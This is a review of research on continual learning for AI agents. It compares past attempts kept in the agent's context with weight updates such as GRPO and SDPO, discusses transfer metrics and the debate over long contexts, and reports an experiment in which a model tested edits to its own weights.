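| Past attempts | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Past attempts and SDPO | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Past attempts and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Using past attempts had a large advantage over GRPO alone, even under the worst of the four rules, which averaged 43.5% with fixed weights. The exception was the database tasks, where GRPO did slightly better. That environment had twice as many tasks as the others, which gave GRPO more time to learn. The context also filled up, so under a rule that dropped the oldest attempts, the agent had records of only about 19 of the 43 earlier tasks when it reached the last database task.

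The benefit of combining stored text with weight updates is less certain. In the five orders, adding GRPO changed the best context-only average by −0.6, 2.5, 0.4, 6.7 and 2.3 points, so the overall gain of 2.2 points could be due to chance. But GRPO raised the average under all four rules, by 3 points overall. The largest gain, 6.3 points, came under a rule that also kept failed attempts, and GRPO helped there in all 20 combinations of environment and order. Two further series, each run in one order, gave gains of 6.4 and 4.3 points.

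SDPO received 48 attempts per task and took 3 training steps, while GRPO received 32 attempts and took 8 steps. The comparison is therefore between two complete procedures, and it doesn't show which training rule learns more from the same experience.

All the methods also had dozens of graded attempts at each task, each in a fresh copy of the environment. Few working agents have this advantage. An office agent usually gets one attempt at a claim. It could keep a record of that attempt, but GRPO would have no other attempts to compare it with.

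### Shorter work and skipped checks

Agents with past attempts in their context took fewer turns in every environment, even when the researchers counted only successful attempts. In the file apps, the agents almost stopped looking up how to call each app, because the past attempts already contained working calls. Fewer attempts ran out of turns before the agent submitted an answer.

But the records also encouraged the agent to skip steps that depended on the new task. A database's structure stays the same from task to task, so looking it up again is often unnecessary. But a new query may be wrong, and the agent can find that out only by running it. As the series went on, the agent increasingly submitted database corrections without running any query first. On the last task in one ordering, it ran no queries in any of its 16 attempts, while the unadapted agent ran queries in all 16.

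In another task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill four ways and request the shares from three roommates. In one attempt, the agent with past records found the right roommates but asked each for $31.25 and submitted immediately. With GRPO added, it calculated 119/4 = 29.75, read back the three requests and then submitted.

GRPO can correct such a shortcut because it rewards the result. An attempt that copies a familiar routine and gets the amount wrong receives a lower reward than one that calculates it correctly. In all four environments, adding GRPO brought back some inspection or testing, and the agent still made few repeated lookups. SDPO did this less consistently. Mirtaheri and colleagues hypothesize that its teacher, which has already seen a solution or feedback, may not need to explore and may train the student to explore less, even though the student lacks that information.

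They also caution that the extra checks may not have caused the higher scores, and their examples support this. With GRPO, all 16 attempts at the electricity bill succeeded, although only 44% inspected the final state. On one database task, all 16 attempts with past records and GRPO ran a query, but only 2 succeeded. None of the attempts with past records and SDPO ran a query, yet 6 succeeded. Forcing an agent to check, or preventing it from checking, would test more directly whether checking raises scores.

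### Removing one store at a time

Mirtaheri and colleagues tested where the learning was stored by taking agents that had used both stores and removing either the records or the weight changes. Agents that kept both did best in all eight comparisons. On software repair, one agent succeeded 43.8% of the time with both, 32.1% with only the new weights and 23.6% with only the records. In the file apps, agents with only the new weights did worse than the original model, possibly because the weights had adjusted to a context that was no longer there.

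These tests used tasks that the agents had already seen, so the new weights could have memorised solutions, and the results don't show how the agents would perform on new tasks in the same environment. The researchers also tested only one order.

In another test, agents received records from the wrong environment. Records from each of the other three environments improved software repair but lowered success in the file apps. A record of laboratory work contains no facts about the xarray library, so part of the benefit in software repair must have come from something more general, such as a reminder to submit before the turns run out. That part is closer to elicitation than to learning about the environment.

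### Measuring backward and forward transfer

An average success rate can hide forgetting. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, therefore tested a model on every stage of a series after each stage of learning. Let R(i, j) be the score on stage j after the model has learned from stages 1 to i, with i = 0 before any learning. For K stages,

backward transfer = average of R(K, k) − R(k, k) for k = 1 to K − 1

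forward transfer = average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k) for k = 2 to K.

Backward transfer compares the model's final score on an old stage with its score just after learning that stage. Forward transfer measures how much learning earlier stages improved the model's score on a stage it hasn't learned yet. Here is an invented case with two stages.

| | Score on stage 1 | Score on stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
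| At the start | 40 | 30 |
| After learning stage 1 | 70 | 35 |
| After learning stage 2 | 50 | 65 |

Backward transfer is 50 − 70 = −20, and forward transfer is 35 − 30 = +5. The model lost much of what it had learned in stage 1 but still scored 10 points higher than at the start. Neither measure includes the 30 points it gained by learning stage 2, and a model that learned nothing would show no forgetting, so an evaluator should publish the whole table as well.

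### Eight methods under four kinds of change

Harrington and colleagues tested eight methods, mainly on Qwen3-8B. GEPA and ACE revised text, while GRPO and ordinary fine-tuning changed the weights. SDFT fine-tuned the model while keeping its predictions close to those from the previous stage. Cartridges compressed material into a small block of trained internal states that the model could use like a prompt. In-place TTT changed the weights for each input and reset them afterwards, although the researchers also gave its model some longer-lasting training between stages. The eighth method was SDPO.

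The model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. GEPA's performance on finance rose by almost 40% and then fell nearly to its starting level during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting score on all three subjects. But the protocol let GEPA carry forward only one prompt. In practice, a developer could save the finance prompt and reload it for financial questions, which is much easier than repairing damaged weights. Answers in the wrong format also scored zero, so some of the apparent forgetting may have been a failure to follow the required format.

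The researchers tested the methods on facts that had changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and on facts that had stayed the same. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, which suggests that it was corrupting knowledge that should have stayed the same.

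That result mostly disappeared when the researchers cleaned the data. Many of the supposed changes had been reformatted text or reordered lists, and the original scoring gave no credit below a fixed level of word overlap. On the cleaned version, SDFT neither learned the new facts nor harmed the old ones. GRPO and SDPO both scored about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for SDPO's starting point. Both also largely preserved the unchanged facts. The evidence better supports the conclusion that most methods learned very little.

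In the slow-drift test, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. SDFT's accuracy on future years reached about 62%, while GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on them. GRPO suffers because a good argument can lead to a wrong prediction and a bad one to a right prediction. But each year had only 50 test reports. After the model had learned from 2019, only the 2020 reports were still in the future, so a score of 62% would have a standard error of about 7 points. Always predicting the more common direction might also have beaten 50%.

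Some tasks accumulate state, so each step depends on the last. In a copy of Gmail, for example, an agent might create a label, rename it and then apply it to an email. Harrington and colleagues tested only two methods on these tasks, ACE and fine-tuning. On three-step chains, ACE raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%, and fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's from zero to 40.0%. On ten-step chains, success was close to zero.

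These two gains don't show whether stored text or weight updates work better. The models differed in size, and fine-tuning used more than a thousand successful runs from a larger model, while ACE used about 30 chains of the agent's own work. ACE also had no separate set of test chains.

### Two methods called SDPO

The two comparisons cite the same 2026 paper by Hübotter and colleagues but use the name SDPO for different procedures. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran the self-distillation method described above, in which a teacher with extra information assigns probabilities to the student's tokens.

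Harrington and colleagues call their method "sequential DPO". DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of answers by making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. At each stage, the model from the previous stage wrote the answers, and their scores determined which ones to prefer. Unlike self-distillation with hindsight (SDPO), this method had no teacher that saw a solution or an error message. Because the methods differ, neither SDPO's poor result in the file apps nor sequential DPO's success in learning changed facts is evidence about the other method.

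### Why other experiments disagree

Mirtaheri and colleagues cite evidence for both learning in context and weight updates. By their account, Lampinen and colleagues found in 2025 that models could generalise more flexibly from a fixed set of data when it was in the context than when they were fine-tuned on it. Fallah and colleagues, who presented the CLaaS system in June 2026, found that weight updates outperformed learning in context when a model was given a stream of adversarial instruction-following tasks.

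The kind of lesson may explain much of the difference. A past attempt shows an agent exactly how to call an app, so the agent can copy the call. An adversarial instruction may require the model to resist a habit, which a record of earlier failures may not be enough to change. But the experiments also differ in their data, models and training procedures, and none varied these one at a time.

Harrington and colleagues concluded that prompt-based methods were insufficient in most of their settings, while Mirtaheri and colleagues found that context gave the largest gain. The first study tested GEPA and ACE, which distil experience into a prompt or a playbook, on finance and biology questions. The second kept whole attempts, and its tasks shared an environment, so old details were often useful again. The finance and biology questions have much less in common with each other.

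Learning new facts can require both stored text and weight updates. Inc. Russia reports on Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology that trains models on invented events dated 2030 to 2035. Training raised Llama 3.1's accuracy to 73.7%, compared with 63.3% for one of the best alternatives, and helped most on questions that connected several events. Searching an external database worked better for exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed. An agent that files tax returns might benefit from training on how the rules relate to each other, but it should look up the current year's thresholds.

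### Whether long contexts could replace weight updates

Dwarkesh Patel brought wide attention to this question with a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, his interview show about AI. He argued that companies were holding back from language models because it was hard to get humanlike work out of them, not because the companies were stubborn. He had spent over a hundred hours building language model tools for his podcast. According to Transformer's summary, he thinks the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck that researchers will not remove within a few years.

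That August, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the problem might be easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. In Transformer's quotations, neither man specified whether the solution would involve changing a model's weights. Someone who counts a reliable memory as continual learning could consider the prediction fulfilled even though Patel did not.

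Other writers doubted that the question mattered so much. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that scaling up existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought models could transform society even without continual learning, and in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* he was less sceptical than Patel about the pace of progress.

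In June 2026, Patel himself set out the argument for long contexts in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast. Employees often need six months to become productive, so if a model could keep six months of experience in its context and learn well from it, nobody would need to change its weights. Training may be inefficient, but a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

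The amount of text is a practical obstacle. An agent that produced and read 200,000 tokens a day would accumulate 25 million over six months, or 125 working days. Transformer puts the longest context windows of several models at 1 to 2 million tokens. Longer windows or good summaries could make the text fit, but a model must also be able to use what the window contains. Dorovatas and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning gets worse as contexts grow, and Patel quotes Amodei as saying that this can happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than it later has to handle.

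Patel also objects that a context helps only one agent, while updated weights could give every user the benefit of what the model learned from millions of tasks. He estimates that 30% to 50% of an AI company's computing power goes to running models, and considers it wasteful that the models learn so little from it. He also thinks that compressing experience into weights helps a learner generalise. The finding by Lampinen and colleagues is evidence against this claim, at least for ordinary fine-tuning.

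His argument also points to a difficulty for weight updates. Current training works best on tasks that a model can repeat thousands of times in identical copies. GRPO, for example, needs a group of attempts at each task. Nobody can replay an election or a court case like this. Models learn from one real case much better in context than through their weights, so moving deployment experience into weights would require training methods that learn more from less data.

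Dorovatas and colleagues propose updating both stored text and weights, but the weights less often. New experience would go into the context, then into a long-term external memory, and only occasionally into the model's weights, perhaps during idle periods. Lessons that come up often would then stop taking up context, and the model would have fewer chances to forget because its weights would rarely change. Their position paper doesn't test this design. The combined agents of Mirtaheri and colleagues are only partial evidence for it, because their weights changed several times per task. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that an agent can adapt without losing old knowledge if only its memory changes, not the base model.

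The disagreement would narrow if researchers ran an agent in one workplace for six months and compared a long context, a searchable memory and regular weight updates at the same total cost. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran at most 64 tasks in a series.

### Models whose weights change with use

Transformer states that developers freeze a frontier model's weights once they deploy it. Customers can still train adapters for some models, for instance through Google's Vertex AI platform. A developer can also train a new version on data from users and release it. If the developer did this every few hours, users might hardly notice the difference from continuous learning. But such updates would reflect what many users did, so they might not teach the model one company's date format.

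Researchers are also testing models that edit their own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment from November 2026 by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues. They gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights, a set of graded maths problems and a programming workspace without training tools. The model could test an edit on itself up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it.

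In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, while another raised it by only half a point, which could be due to chance. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. Each session started from the original weights, so the model never built on an earlier improvement.
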